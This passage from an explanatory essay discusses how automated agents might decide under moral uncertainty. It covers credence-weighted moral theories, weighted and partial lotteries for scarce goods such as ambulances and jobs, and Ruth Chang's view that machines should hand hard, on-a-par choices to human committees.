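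The planner took no more than about 60 milliseconds on a laptop, but its developers expect the time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem and recommend it for small ones. Its decisions follow the rankings that people give it, and it can present the arguments behind them. But a ranking is an extreme exchange rate between theories, because the slightest consideration under a higher-ranked theory outweighs the gravest under a lower-ranked one. Between theories of equal rank, an indefensible theft counts as much as an indefensible death, which is why Hal waits in the simple version.

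The methods described so far hold an agent's credences constant across the options in a decision. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the circumstances. In their example, the firefighting robot is now in a hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time can't forecast well. The duty to rescue the patient doesn't depend on a forecast. So the robot should trust its utilitarian theory less about the left room than about the right.

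Suppose the robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, it multiplies the utilitarian credence by a reliability factor of 0.1 and rescales both credences to add up to 1, which gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

The adjustment can override a preference shared by all the theories under consideration. In another version of the case, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of every act, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates only where it doesn't. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism. The left room is better under both theories, and its weighted total is 2.2, compared with 1.2 for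 the right room. But the two-level score for the right room rests on a rule about saving lives, while the other three scores rest on shaky forecasts. The credences for the right room therefore shift to 0.13 and 0.87, its total rises to about 2.61, and the robot goes right.

Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods has this feature and argue that it is harmless. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, a statistical puzzle. For example, the University of California, Berkeley once admitted a higher share of male applicants than female applicants, although in Szabo and Modgil's account each department admitted a higher share of women. More women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

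The robot's reversal depends on where each theory's zero is set, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Adding 10 to both act-utilitarian scores makes them 11 and 10. The theory's ranking and the gap between the rooms stay the same, but the totals become 8.2 for the left room and 3.9 for the right, and the robot goes left. In the ordinary sum, such a shift raises every option's total equally and does not change the choice. Varying the credences by option therefore requires a meaningful zero on every theory as well as a common unit. The robot could handle bad forecasts less drastically by spreading its probabilities over the possible lengths of the blockade and recalculating the utilitarian scores, as Jill does with her drugs. Szabo and Modgil have not built a running system, and they do not claim that agents ought to adjust credences by their formulas.

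### Where arbitrary choices come back in

A calculating agent can give a reason for each decision, but people still have to supply its inputs. The ambulance case shows how much the decision depends on those inputs. In the last column of this table, the spreads are equalised over the options in the decision.

| Change to the ambulance case | Winner by expected choiceworthiness | Winner with equal spreads |
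|---|---|---|
| None | Bell | Bell |
| Triple the queue view's scores | Ito | Bell |
| Raise credence in the queue view from 0.40 to 0.51 | Ito | Ito |
| Leave out the years view | Bell | Ito |
| Allow the ambulance to stay at the depot | Bell | Ito |

The credences have the weakest support in the literature. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be reasonably unsure of their moral views, but otherwise set aside the question of what credences to have. Ecoffet and Lehman hope that future agents will revise their own credences from experience, but it is not obvious what experience would count as evidence. A patient's recovery is evidence about a treatment, but Ito's death while waiting would not show that the queue view is false, since its supporters never denied that people can die waiting.

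Choosing the scales is even harder, because there may be no correct choice. The builders can use a shared unit, equal variance or a ranking, and each option is supported by a reason about the procedure itself, such as giving every theory proportional influence. But these reasons support different methods, which would send the ambulance to different people. An agent that is unsure which method is correct faces the same kind of problem about methods that it faced about moral theories.

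The list of theories receives the least attention of the inputs, although it can matter as much as the others. Dropping the years view, which has the lowest credence of the three, and rescaling the remaining credences raises the queue view to 0.53, and it then wins on equal spreads. Overlooking a view has the same effect as giving it a credence of zero, and the calculation will not reveal the omission.

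Defenders of the method can reply that rough inputs are often good enough. MacAskill and colleagues do not require exact credences, and the town could run the calculation with every set of inputs that someone could reasonably defend. If Bell wins every time, choosing one set over another is arbitrary but harmless, like choosing between two identical vials. This reply is good when the theories largely agree or one option is far worse, and in those cases the method has an advantage over a machine built on a single theory.

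Calculating with moral uncertainty helps less in the case of Ito and Bell. Credences of 0.40 and 0.51 in the queue view both seem defensible, but they would lead the agent to send the ambulance to different people. If the builders have no reason to prefer one figure, they are in the same position as the officials who had to pick a distance penalty for livers. The agent will still report a definite winner and give a reason for choosing that option, but the arbitrary step will be hidden in its settings.

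An agent that detected such a case could stop calculating and settle it in some other way, such as by chance. Kolker and colleagues exclude plans that leave the decision to chance from their planner, partly for simplicity and partly because, they write, randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

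## The view that a lottery can be the principled choice

Some schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and health services have drawn lots for scarce COVID-19 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite these precedents and argue that machines should often do the same. Many people suspect, however, that chance has no place in a serious decision. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would settle important matters by tossing a coin.

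Defenders of lotteries claim that a reason for using a particular procedure can be good enough to decide who waits for an ambulance, though none of them thinks that a draw discovers the right answer. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several such reasons. These support different kinds of draw, so it matters which reason a town relies on.

### Equal claims to one ambulance

John Broome gave the best-known argument from fairness in "Fairness" (1990). In his sense, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it, for example because she needs or deserves it. Jain and colleagues distinguish claims from benefits and rights. Once a utilitarian has added up the benefits and given a kidney to one patient, there is nothing more to say about the other patient. But the other patient's claim remains even after somebody else gets the kidney. Unlike a right, though,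 a claim doesn't settle by itself what others must do.

Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, which can't be divided. Broome thinks that giving it to one patient without a draw overrides the other's claim. A draw at least gives each of them a chance, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. In the exact tie between Ito and Bell, the loading order gave Bell no chance, while a fair draw would have given him an even chance. He might still have ended up waiting, and a chance of getting an ambulance is worth much less than getting one. But he could no longer complain that the service ignored a claim as good as Ito's.

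John Taurek had gone further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). In his example, one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance of living. He reasoned that each person stands to lose only their own life, and that nobody suffers the five losses together. Most philosophers disagree, because the coin leads to three deaths on average, compared with one if the five get the drug. A compromise gives each person a one-in-six chance and lets the five pool theirs, so the five get the drug five times in six and about 1.7 people die on average. Broome's argument doesn't commit a town to Taurek's coin, because he thinks other considerations, such as the number of lives at stake, can outweigh fairness.

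Exact ties are rare, so the argument would have little practical use if it applied only to them. Broome extends it to near-ties. He argues that if fairness requires equal chances when claims are exactly equal, it is implausible that a person with a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better odds.

Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions for an algorithm. A stronger claim must bring a higher chance, and every claim must bring some chance. One rule that meets both conditions gives each person a chance equal to their claim score divided by the sum of all scores. If claims to a kidney depend on the probability of survival, patients with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get chances of 51 and 49 per cent, whereas a ranking would always give the kidney to the first patient.

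Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when the claims differ greatly in strength. If two patients have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a weighted lottery will give the second patient the kidney one time in a hundred, even though it will almost certainly not save them. In Hooker's own example, one person will die without a medicine and the other will lose a finger. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. In one version, the strongest claimants get half the places without a draw. The next-strongest enter a lottery for the other half, with two people for each place, and everyone else gets nothing.

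This answers Hooker, but Broome's argument against sharp cut-offs also applies to the boundaries of the group in the draw. A person just below the group has no chance, while someone with a barely stronger claim has a chance of about a half. The partial lottery improves matters by replacing one jump from no chance to certainty with two jumps of about half that size, but somebody still has to decide how wide the group should be.

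Weighted lotteries face a further problem in the original choice between Ito and Bell. To set odds in proportion to the strength of each person's claim, the builders would need to know how to weigh waiting against illness, which they didn't know before. Jain and colleagues concede that it is often unclear which reasons count as claims and how to compare them, but they add that every allocation method has this problem.

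An even draw needs less information, because the agent has to judge only that neither claim is clearly stronger. It also fits the small-improvement test, since Ito's chance would still be one half if she had called one minute earlier.

### Keeping bad reasons out

Peter Stone, who distinguished picking from drawing lots, agrees with Broome that justice calls for a lottery between equal claims. But in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) he argues that lotteries are valuable because they keep reasons of any kind from influencing the choice. Once the chooser has used all the good reasons, only bad ones are left, such as friendship, prejudice or a bribe, and a draw excludes them. Stone calls this the sanitising effect of lotteries. Since a draw excludes good reasons too, his argument supports holding one only after the chooser has used them all.

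Friendship and bribes don't influence a dispatch agent, but it may have learned from past records that callers with a certain accent or postcode tended to get help first. A learned tie-breaker could repeat that pattern, while a random draw would not.

Jain and colleagues add that the data often do not distinguish one person from another. In one standard dataset for predicting whether people have high or low incomes, 95 per cent of people have the same recorded features as examples from both income groups. A system that always selects the person with the highest prediction may therefore be stereotyping. An applicant with a strong claim can get a low score because the few similar people in the records happened to have weak claims. A lottery that gave such applicants equal chances would avoid the stereotype, but one weighted by the same scores would partly reproduce it.

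Human decisions are already inconsistent. Judges, for example, disagree with each other about the same case and with their own past decisions about similar ones. Jain and colleagues deny that this inconsistency serves the same purpose as a lottery, because nothing makes human errors fall on people in proportion to their claims. Social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

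### Opponents and short memories

Icard sets fairness aside and asks when an agent that only wants the best results should randomise. He finds two reasons. One is that an agent may run out of time to think when the best option it has found so far involves chance. His example is a footballer taking a penalty. The goalkeeper might anticipate any argument for kicking left, and the kicker cannot work out in time who will outguess whom. If he scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, choosing a side at random guarantees him an even chance of scoring.

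The other reason is limited memory, which matters even for an agent with unlimited time to think. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs and has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a patrol officer at each. She loses 20 points for a ticket, so she loses 2 on average for each sign she ignores. Stopping wears out the car at a growing rate, and the total loss from wear is 1.1 raised to the number of stops. Her best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, for a total expected loss of about 27.1 points.

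A driver with no memory of earlier signs can't carry out that plan, because she doesn't know how many times she has stopped. If she always stops, her loss is about 28.1, and if she never stops, it is 71. If she instead drives through each sign with probability 0.1, she comes close to the right proportion of stops without keeping count, and her expected loss falls to about 27.4.

Icard gives a second example with a coin that lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, each equally likely. An agent watches the tosses and must keep guessing which coin it is, but it can remember only its current guess. The best fixed rule starts by guessing the 99 per cent coin and switches for good at the first tail. After 100 tosses it is right about 68 per cent of the time, but after 500 it does barely better than chance, because even the 99 per cent coin will almost certainly have produced a tail by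 then. If the agent instead has about a 3 per cent chance of switching back each time it sees a head, it is right at least 77 per cent of the time after the first few dozen tosses.

These results show that randomising can be strictly better than any fixed rule, but they give a dispatch agent little reason to draw lots, because a town that wanted to split close cases evenly between the sicker and the earlier caller could keep a log and alternate. The memory argument is stronger when many copies of a system act separately and share no record.

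A more practical reason for a lottery is that people change their behaviour when they can predict a machine. Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021), in *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, imagine automated cars that, when a crash is unavoidable, always hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes serious injury less likely. Motorcyclists would then have a reason to ride without helmets. An even draw between the two would remove that reason. In dispatch, callers who know that the highest severity score always gets priority have a reason to exaggerate. A draw weighted by severity would still reward exaggeration, though less.

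Erdélyi and colleagues also argue that a machine should randomise when it lacks information. In their example, a car must harm either its two passengers or six pedestrians on a crossing where the traffic lights have failed, and the car cannot tell which group is at fault. Harming the group at fault counts as no loss, and harming the innocent group counts as a loss of one point per person. They treat the environment as an opponent that assigns fault to maximise the car's loss. Against such an opponent, the car should harm the passengers with probability 6/8 and the pedestrians with probability 2/8. Its expected loss is then 1.5 whichever group is at fault.

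The environment is not an adversary, though. If the groups are equally likely to be at fault, always harming the passengers has an expected loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is lower than the lottery's 1.5. The lottery is better only for a designer who wants protection against the worst case, in which the passengers are innocent and the fixed policy loses 2. Erdélyi and colleagues prove a separate result about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. When the data give no information about which of two categories is correct, a random answer is wrong exactly as often as a fixed one. This shows that choosing at random can be harmless, but it gives no reason to prefer doing so.

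They also surveyed 207 people about automated decisions: 53 Australian schoolteachers, 124 Americans with graduate degrees who answered online, 17 visitors to a university open day and 13 computing academics. One question was about a car that must hit one of two pedestrians and chooses at random. Most groups leaned towards a mixture of computer and human involvement. Another question was about an airline that has to remove one of several equally deserving passengers from a flight. Respondents strongly favoured the computer in this case, and fewer than 13 per cent of the online group chose the answer that most favoured a human. Erdélyi and colleagues conclude that society seems to accept random decisions by machines, though they note reluctance when lives are at stake.

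The survey gives this conclusion weak support. In the question about the car, respondents were told that the choice would be random and asked whether a human driver could make an equally good or better random choice. The airline question likewise compared people with computers as sources of randomness. Someone could trust a computer to toss a fair coin and still object to deciding that way. The paper also calls the difference between the two scenarios significant among academics (p = 0.0914) and open-day visitors (p = 0.116), although it sets its threshold for significance at 0.05. A 2010 study by Keren and Teigen, which Icard cites, suggests the opposite conclusion, since people were reluctant to leave significant, morally charged choices to a chance device even when they judged the options to be on a par.

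### The same mistake ten times over

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman offer a reason for randomising that depends on how widely a system is used. In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), they argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually does the applicant no special moral wrong. An applicant rejected by one firm for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but if many firms use the same system, they will all reject her for the same reason.

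If ten employers share a system that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good candidates, then out of 1,000 good candidates, all ten employers reject the same 100. If each employer instead has its own system with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject a given good candidate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The employers still make 1,000 wrongful rejections on average, but these are spread among about 650 people, and almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten.

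Real systems lie between these extremes, since different firms often train their systems on similar data. But sharing is common, and Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same hiring vendor. These employers could reduce the overlap by buying different systems, or they could keep the shared one and each hold its own lottery among the candidates near the cut-off.

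Such draws sometimes select a weaker candidate over a stronger one. When Jain and colleagues simulated selection with places for a quarter of the applicants, their partial lottery reduced the expected number of successful selections by about 2 per cent. With more than two employers, the share of people whom every employer rejected fell by over 20 per cent.

Jain and colleagues found smaller losses in accuracy when they used Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to give job-search help to the people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained eleven versions of a model, each on a different half of the training data. People whom all eleven versions selected got a place outright, and people whom only some selected entered a draw, with odds based on how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, 15 per cent of the people entered the draw, which filled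 32 per cent of the places. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. A draw of the same size among the people nearest the cut-off lowered it to 63.7 per cent.

This method uses the lottery only where the models disagree, so it loses little reliable information. The argument from scale applies less well to ambulances, because a job applicant who loses one draw can enter nine more, while Bell may not live long enough to call again. Scale matters in dispatch mainly because one vendor's software could put the same kind of patient at the back of the queue in every town.

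### What mixing costs

The standard objection to choosing by lottery comes from decision theory. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness never gains by leaving a choice to chance. In the ambulance example, going to Ito scored 4 and going to Bell scored 6.2. An agent that goes to Ito with probability 0.4, to match its credence in the queue view, has an expected score of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6.2 = 5.32, which is lower than the 6.2 it would get by simply going to Bell.

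Changing the odds would not help, because the value of a draw is an average of the values of its outcomes, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. If the options tie, a draw is no better or worse than taking whichever comes first. Icard accepts this reasoning for an agent that can assign probabilities, compare the options and carry out any plan. His reasons for randomising apply only to agents that fall short of that ideal.

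Peter Diamond had given a different reply in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi's argument that society should maximise the sum of its members' welfare. Suppose society can give a benefit to A for certain, or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. Total welfare is the same either way, so the two options are equally good on Harsanyi's theory. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives B a "fair shake". If he is right, judging the options only by who ends up with the benefit leaves out the chance each person had of getting it.

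The agent can include the missing value by treating the draw as a third option with its own score for fairness. Before fairness is counted, a draw at odds of 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.88 less than going straight to Bell, and a draw at even odds scores 1.1 less. The draw is the best option if its fairness score is larger than this shortfall. The agent can still use the calculation, but somebody has to decide how many points a fair chance is worth, which is as difficult as setting the other scales.

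The shortfall is itself uncertain. If the credence in the queue view rises from 0.40 to 0.51, and the other two views share the rest in the same proportions as before, Ito scores 5.10 and Bell about 5.06. An even draw then falls only about 0.02 short of Ito's score. Both credences seemed defensible, so the agent cannot confidently say that the draw sacrifices much. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that the predicted benefit a lottery appears to give up may be an illusion, because the estimates were never that precise.

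Diamond's reply has a further difficulty, which the economist Mark Machina illustrated in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Suppose the coin favours her daughter. The mother can now give her daughter the treat or toss again, and since she prefers tossing, she seems to have a reason to keep tossing forever. The natural answer is that her son has already had his chance, so a second toss would be unfair to her daughter. A machine can follow the same reasoning only if its score for an outcome depends on how the outcome came about, so that sending the ambulance to Ito after a draw scores differently from sending it to her without one.

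### Who answers for the draw

Wang raises a different worry about responsibility. Randomising cuts the causal chain between an agent's internal states and its choice, so it partly releases the agent from accountability. He makes the point conditionally, because most philosophers doubt that a machine can be accountable at all. If some machines can be, he thinks they can be held accountable for a choice between incommensurable options only if they make it themselves instead of leaving it to chance.

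The worry is easier to assess with a human chooser. Suppose a hospital manager draws lots for the last ventilator and includes a patient who would recover without it. If that patient wins and another dies, the manager cannot blame the draw, because he is responsible for holding it, choosing who entered and setting the odds. A dispatch agent that holds a draw is in a similar position. Its internal states produced the judgement that Ito's and Bell's claims were close, and that judgement led to the draw, so chance determined only which of them won.

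So the manager and the agent, or the people who built it, remain accountable for everything except which person won. If the claims really were equal, there was no reason for one person to win rather than another, and demanding a reason would invite them to make one up. Icard notes that people sometimes value lotteries for this feature, because a draw can seem fairer and less agonising when the result is separate from anybody's motives.

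Wang's worry applies more strongly to careless or dishonest use. An operator could label every awkward case a tie, draw lots and escape blame for decisions that deserved more thought. The remedy is to hold the operator accountable for judging the claims to be close, which requires a record of the reasons considered before the draw. Even with a well-documented lottery, nobody favours Ito over Bell and takes responsibility for that choice. This is a serious loss only if some choices require such a person.

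### When a draw is defensible

A lottery is defensible only if the claims are roughly equal, so the agent needs a way to check whether they are. It can rerun its calculation with every reasonable set of credences and scales, and draw lots only if the winner changes, as it does in this case. The town would still have to agree on which sets are reasonable, but it would no longer have to choose a single one.

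The town must also state the probabilities in advance. Bell can then check that his chance was a half, and an auditor can compare a year of results with the published odds. The random variation in a language model's answers does not count as this kind of lottery unless somebody has set the odds.

Nobody should be able to manipulate the lottery. This is hard to ensure because ordinary software produces numbers that only look random, and a person who knows the method and its starting value can predict them. Erdélyi and colleagues point out that car owners or law firms would have a motive to manipulate the draw. Hardware that measures physical noise is harder to predict, but it can also be attacked, and auditing it may require large logs. An operator could also cheat by repeating the draw until a favoured caller wins, so the system should record the first result and allow no second draw.

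Finally, a lottery must not override a decisive reason. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials because a defendant's guilt depends on what she did, and she is not competing with other defendants for a limited supply of acquittals. In dispatch, the reasons can change within seconds. If Ito wins the draw but Bell's heart stops before the ambulance has left, the agent should send the ambulance to Bell.

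## The view that some choices need a person's commitment

A fair draw gives Ito and Bell the same chance of an ambulance, but nobody decides in favour of either of them. Ruth Chang thinks that some choices call for such a decision, and that only a person can make it. She argues that when options are on a par, like the sorbet and the pie, people can still compare them, but their reasons don't settle the choice, even if they know everything relevant to it. In her view, they can settle it by committing to one option, because the commitment gives them a new reason to take it. A machine cannot make that commitment for them, so she thinks it should recognise such choices and hand them over.

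In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang accepts that people may toss a coin when they are uncertain, when their options are impossible to compare, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. But she thinks that when options are on a par, how they compare never permits a coin toss. She treats outside considerations, such as saving time, separately. If she is right and the claims of Ito and Bell are on a par, the town needs an outside reason before it can draw lots.

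### How options can be on a par

The small-improvement test shows that the lemon sorbet and the apple pie are not equally tasty, but it does not show that anyone can compare them. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that people can, because they often choose rationally between such options, such as when choosing a career or a place to live. If the options were impossible to compare, the chooser would have no overall verdict to act on and could only "plump" for one, which Chang regards as stepping outside reason. Someone picking between equal options does have a verdict, which is that they are equal.

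*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) retells another of Chang's arguments. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so people can compare a sculptor's creativity with a composer's. It would be odd if they lost this ability when the composer was Mozart, even though he and Michelangelo may seem too different to compare.

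According to Chang, two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Sorbet is much tastier than a saucer of mud, so the difference favours the sorbet. Two servings of the same sorbet do not differ in tastiness, so they are equal. Sorbet and pie do differ, since one is sharp and cold and the other is sweet and warm, but the difference favours neither, so they are on a par.

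If value worked like weight, parity would be impossible, because when two objects differ in weight, one is always heavier. Chang replies that pleasure, justice and beauty have qualities as well as amounts. This explains what parity would be, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that every difference in value makes one option better. To persuade that person, she has to rely on the small-improvement test and on ruling out other explanations.

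Parity also differs from equality because it is not transitive, and this difference matters for machines. For example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie.

### What a commitment adds

Suppose a student finds a career in law and a career in philosophy on a par. Chang calls the security of law and the intellectual excitement of philosophy "given reasons" because they do not depend on the student's will. If she commits to the excitement, it also gives her a "will-based" reason, and she may then have more reason overall to become a philosopher. Another student in her position could commit to security and have more reason to become a lawyer. Chang thinks that people partly make themselves who they are in this way.

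A person can make a commitment of this kind alone and withdraw it a moment later. A promise, by contrast, must be made to someone, and it gives the promiser a reason only because people already have reason to keep their promises.

Chang has two main arguments that people can create reasons by committing. The first is that a person who commits takes herself to be making something a reason, much as someone who defines a new word takes herself to be giving it a meaning. The second, about freedom, is that if all reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean obeying them, while if they all came from the will, people could give themselves reasons to murder. Chang's theory avoids both results by letting the will create reasons only within limits set by reasons from outside us.

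Neither argument is conclusive. People who take themselves to be creating reasons when they commit can be wrong, just as someone who casts a spell is wrong to think she is changing the world. The argument from freedom explains why people might want the power to create reasons, but wanting it does not show that they have it.

Chang does not think that people must commit to an option. They can instead "drift", which means choosing an option without committing to it, as a student might enter law because it is the easiest path. Drifting is also rational, because neither option is worse than the other.

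### What the machine should do

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, applies the theory to hiring. Current decision software has three satisfactory outputs: choose the first option, choose the second, or toss a coin. She would add a fourth, that the choice is hard. Suppose a factory's software ranks two applicants, Arun and Bing, above all the others. Arun is very productive but poor at solving problems and working with others. Bing is less productive but creative and good in a team. The software reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee meets. If the committee commits the firm to productivity, the software changes the importance of productivity only as much as needed to put Arun ahead, and keeps the other rankings it has already made.

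The change affects later applicants. Charlie and Delicia would once have been a hard case, but Charlie now ranks higher because he is slightly more productive. If the committee had only drifted towards Arun, the software would have recorded that the committee preferred him on this occasion and continued to treat such pairs as hard cases.

The committee must make the commitment itself. Chang argues that even a perfect prediction of what it would commit to could not replace the meeting, much as correctly predicting a couple's wedding vows does not marry them. If the software adjusted itself on the prediction alone, it would rank Charlie above Delicia while the firm's own values still left the matter open. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, similarly allows that AI can help people create will-based reasons. But he argues that where the values of the options leave the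 rational choice open, an AI's help does not change that.

Chang also thinks that some of the inconsistency among judges, which other writers treat as error, arises because hard cases can have more than one defensible answer. This may excuse the individual judge, but it gives a defendant little reason to accept a longer sentence than someone else received for the same offence.

A team led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes has begun to build such software with a British public grant for AI safety. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. One strand is a recruitment tool that flags hard choices for a committee. Another is a prototype app that would help a person make a hard choice by going through the values at stake and asking what she might commit to. The logician Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents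 approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option a value. The faculty's account includes no test results, and Chang acknowledges that the model will be very difficult to build and put into use. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, she still described recognizing hard choices as an expensive repair that AI systems need.

### Why one score leaves no room for parity

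In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Bryce Goodman drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. He starts from the utility function, which scores each option's desirability with a number. A utility function cannot represent two options as on a par, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. He argues that machine learning has the same limit, because training requires a single number that measures how well the system is doing.

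The limit also affects machines that learn people's values from their choices. If Alice takes the pie instead of the sorbet, an engineer who assumes that she has a utility function will infer that she likes the pie at least as much. But if the desserts are on a par for her, she may have committed to the pie or drifted towards it. Wang makes the same point about a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. The record of her booking would be the same in all three cases.

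Goodman's main example is choosing a definition of fairness for hiring software. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes about either sex, so it meets a standard of equal error rates. But it selects twice as many men as women, so it fails a standard of equal selection rates. With these applicants, it can meet both standards only by selecting people without regard to their qualifications. Goodman thinks such definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one, and that leaving the choice to a machine would be both impossible and wrong.

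However, two standards can conflict even when one is plainly more important, so their conflict does not show that they are on a par. Goodman's argument from numbers is also narrower than his conclusion, because it applies only to a machine that ranks options by one score, and a machine can use several scores.

Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that if Chang is right about parity, machines meant to track value face another obstacle. A program can work out which of two people is taller from a single height for each, but parity is not transitive, so they think it allows no such shortcut. Developers would have to record it pair by pair, as they would have to record who loves whom. For 1,000 job applicants, that means 499,500 pairs.

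### Wang's Identification Problem

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that present AI agents cannot deal with hard choices, but he criticises how they reach this conclusion. He makes four complaints about Chang:

- She does not say which kind of AI she means, although an advanced language model can readily label a choice as hard and explain why.
- She takes it for granted that machines need to recognise hard choices, although nobody demanded this of older decision software.
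- She defines hard choices in terms of reasons, while no machine, in his view, responds to reasons.
- She offers no constructive proposal.

The last complaint applies more to her 2024 chapter than to her 2025 draft, which does contain a proposal. The complaint about reasons does not seem to apply to her software, because it only has to find the cases in which people's reasons run out. The second complaint is stronger, and Wang himself tries to answer it by describing the harm that such machines can do.

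Most importantly, developers may be unable to align a machine with human values. If those values do not set an exact exchange rate between safety and speed, a machine that must have one will misrepresent them. People may also distrust the machine, just as they would worry about a student who found Sartre's dilemma easy. And records of human choices are unreliable training data, as the traveller's booking illustrates. Wang grants that older software also needed exact weights, but he thinks this matters more as machines become more general and work with less supervision.

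These harms come from what he calls the Identification Problem. Engineers have two basic ways to pursue several goals at once, and neither distinguishes incommensurable options from equal ones. One is a weighted sum, which always ranks two options or ties them. The other is to keep the Pareto front, which contains every option for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Suppose two shoppers compare a bag of three apples and four oranges with a bag of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper is indifferent between the bags, and the other finds them incommensurable. Both bags are on the front for both shoppers, so one cannot tell from the front which shopper the machine is serving.

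### An ensemble that can disagree

As a remedy, Wang suggests using several weighted sums together. The suggestion draws on a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. A machine built on this idea would contain a scoring model for each permissible set of weights and would rank one option above another only if every model scored it higher.

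Suppose Arun scores 8 for productivity and 3 for teamwork, and Bing scores 4 and 7. Three models weight productivity at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and the rest of the weight goes to teamwork.

| Weight on productivity | Bing (4, 7) | Arun (8, 3) | Arun, slightly improved (8.4, 3) | Arun, much improved (10, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.16 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
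| 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.24 | 7.6 |

The first model ranks Bing above Arun, the second ranks them equally, and the third ranks Arun above Bing, so the machine reports a hard choice. Raising Arun's productivity to 8.4 puts Arun ahead in the second model, but the first still ranks Bing higher, so the pair passes the small-improvement test for incommensurability. With scores of 10 and 4, Arun ranks higher in all three models.

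This example also suggests an answer to Laitinen and Sahlgren. The slightly improved Arun beats the original Arun in every model, yet both are on a par with Bing. The machine derives this non-transitive pattern from two scores for each applicant and three weights, so nobody has to label any pairs.

Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and does not test whether engineers could build it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It also depends heavily on what people put into it. With these two goals, the three models can all tie only if the applicants have identical scores. If a shopper has an exact exchange rate that makes two different bags equal, the machine will not detect the tie unless somebody has told it to use only that rate.

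Disagreement among the models in the ensemble also doesn't show whether the options are incommensurable or the designers just don't know the correct weights. Engineers also compare different weights when they think one set is correct but don't know which, and the models would split in the same way. Wang replies that his method differs because it doesn't assume a correct set exists. This is true, but the difference is in what the designers assume, and nothing in the machine's output confirms their assumption.

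A critic could say that the ensemble replaces one arbitrary weight with two arbitrary limits on the range of weights. The slightly improved Arun beats Bing whenever productivity's weight is above about 0.476. If the permitted weights start at 0.47, the choice is hard, but if they start at 0.48, Arun wins. It is difficult to imagine an argument for permitting 0.47 but nothing lower.

The criticism is fair, but it applies more strongly to a single weight. A weight of 0.51 settles every close case without showing that it was close. The limits of a range affect only cases near its edge, where a mistake means the committee reviews a case it could have skipped or misses one that was nearly clear. The firm can also give a procedure-level reason for a wide or narrow range by weighing the committee's time against how bad it would be to miss a hard case.

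The ensemble could also record commitments. If the committee commits to productivity, the software can drop the models that give it weights of 0.4 and 0.5, and Arun then beats Bing. Charlie, with scores of 6 and 5, would also beat Delicia, with scores of 5 and 6, although the three original models would have split. But with only one model left, the software will never report a hard choice again, so the firm would do better to keep several models with weights above 0.5.

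Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that commitments can create new hard cases. This can happen when a commitment adds a model, but not when it only drops models, because if the remaining models rank two options differently, the full set already did. For example, an applicant with scores of 4 and 9 beats one with scores of 7 and 4 under all three original weights. If the committee replaces the two lower weights with a new weight of 0.7, the remaining original weight and the new one rank the applicants differently, and an easy case becomes hard.

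### Whether a machine could commit for itself

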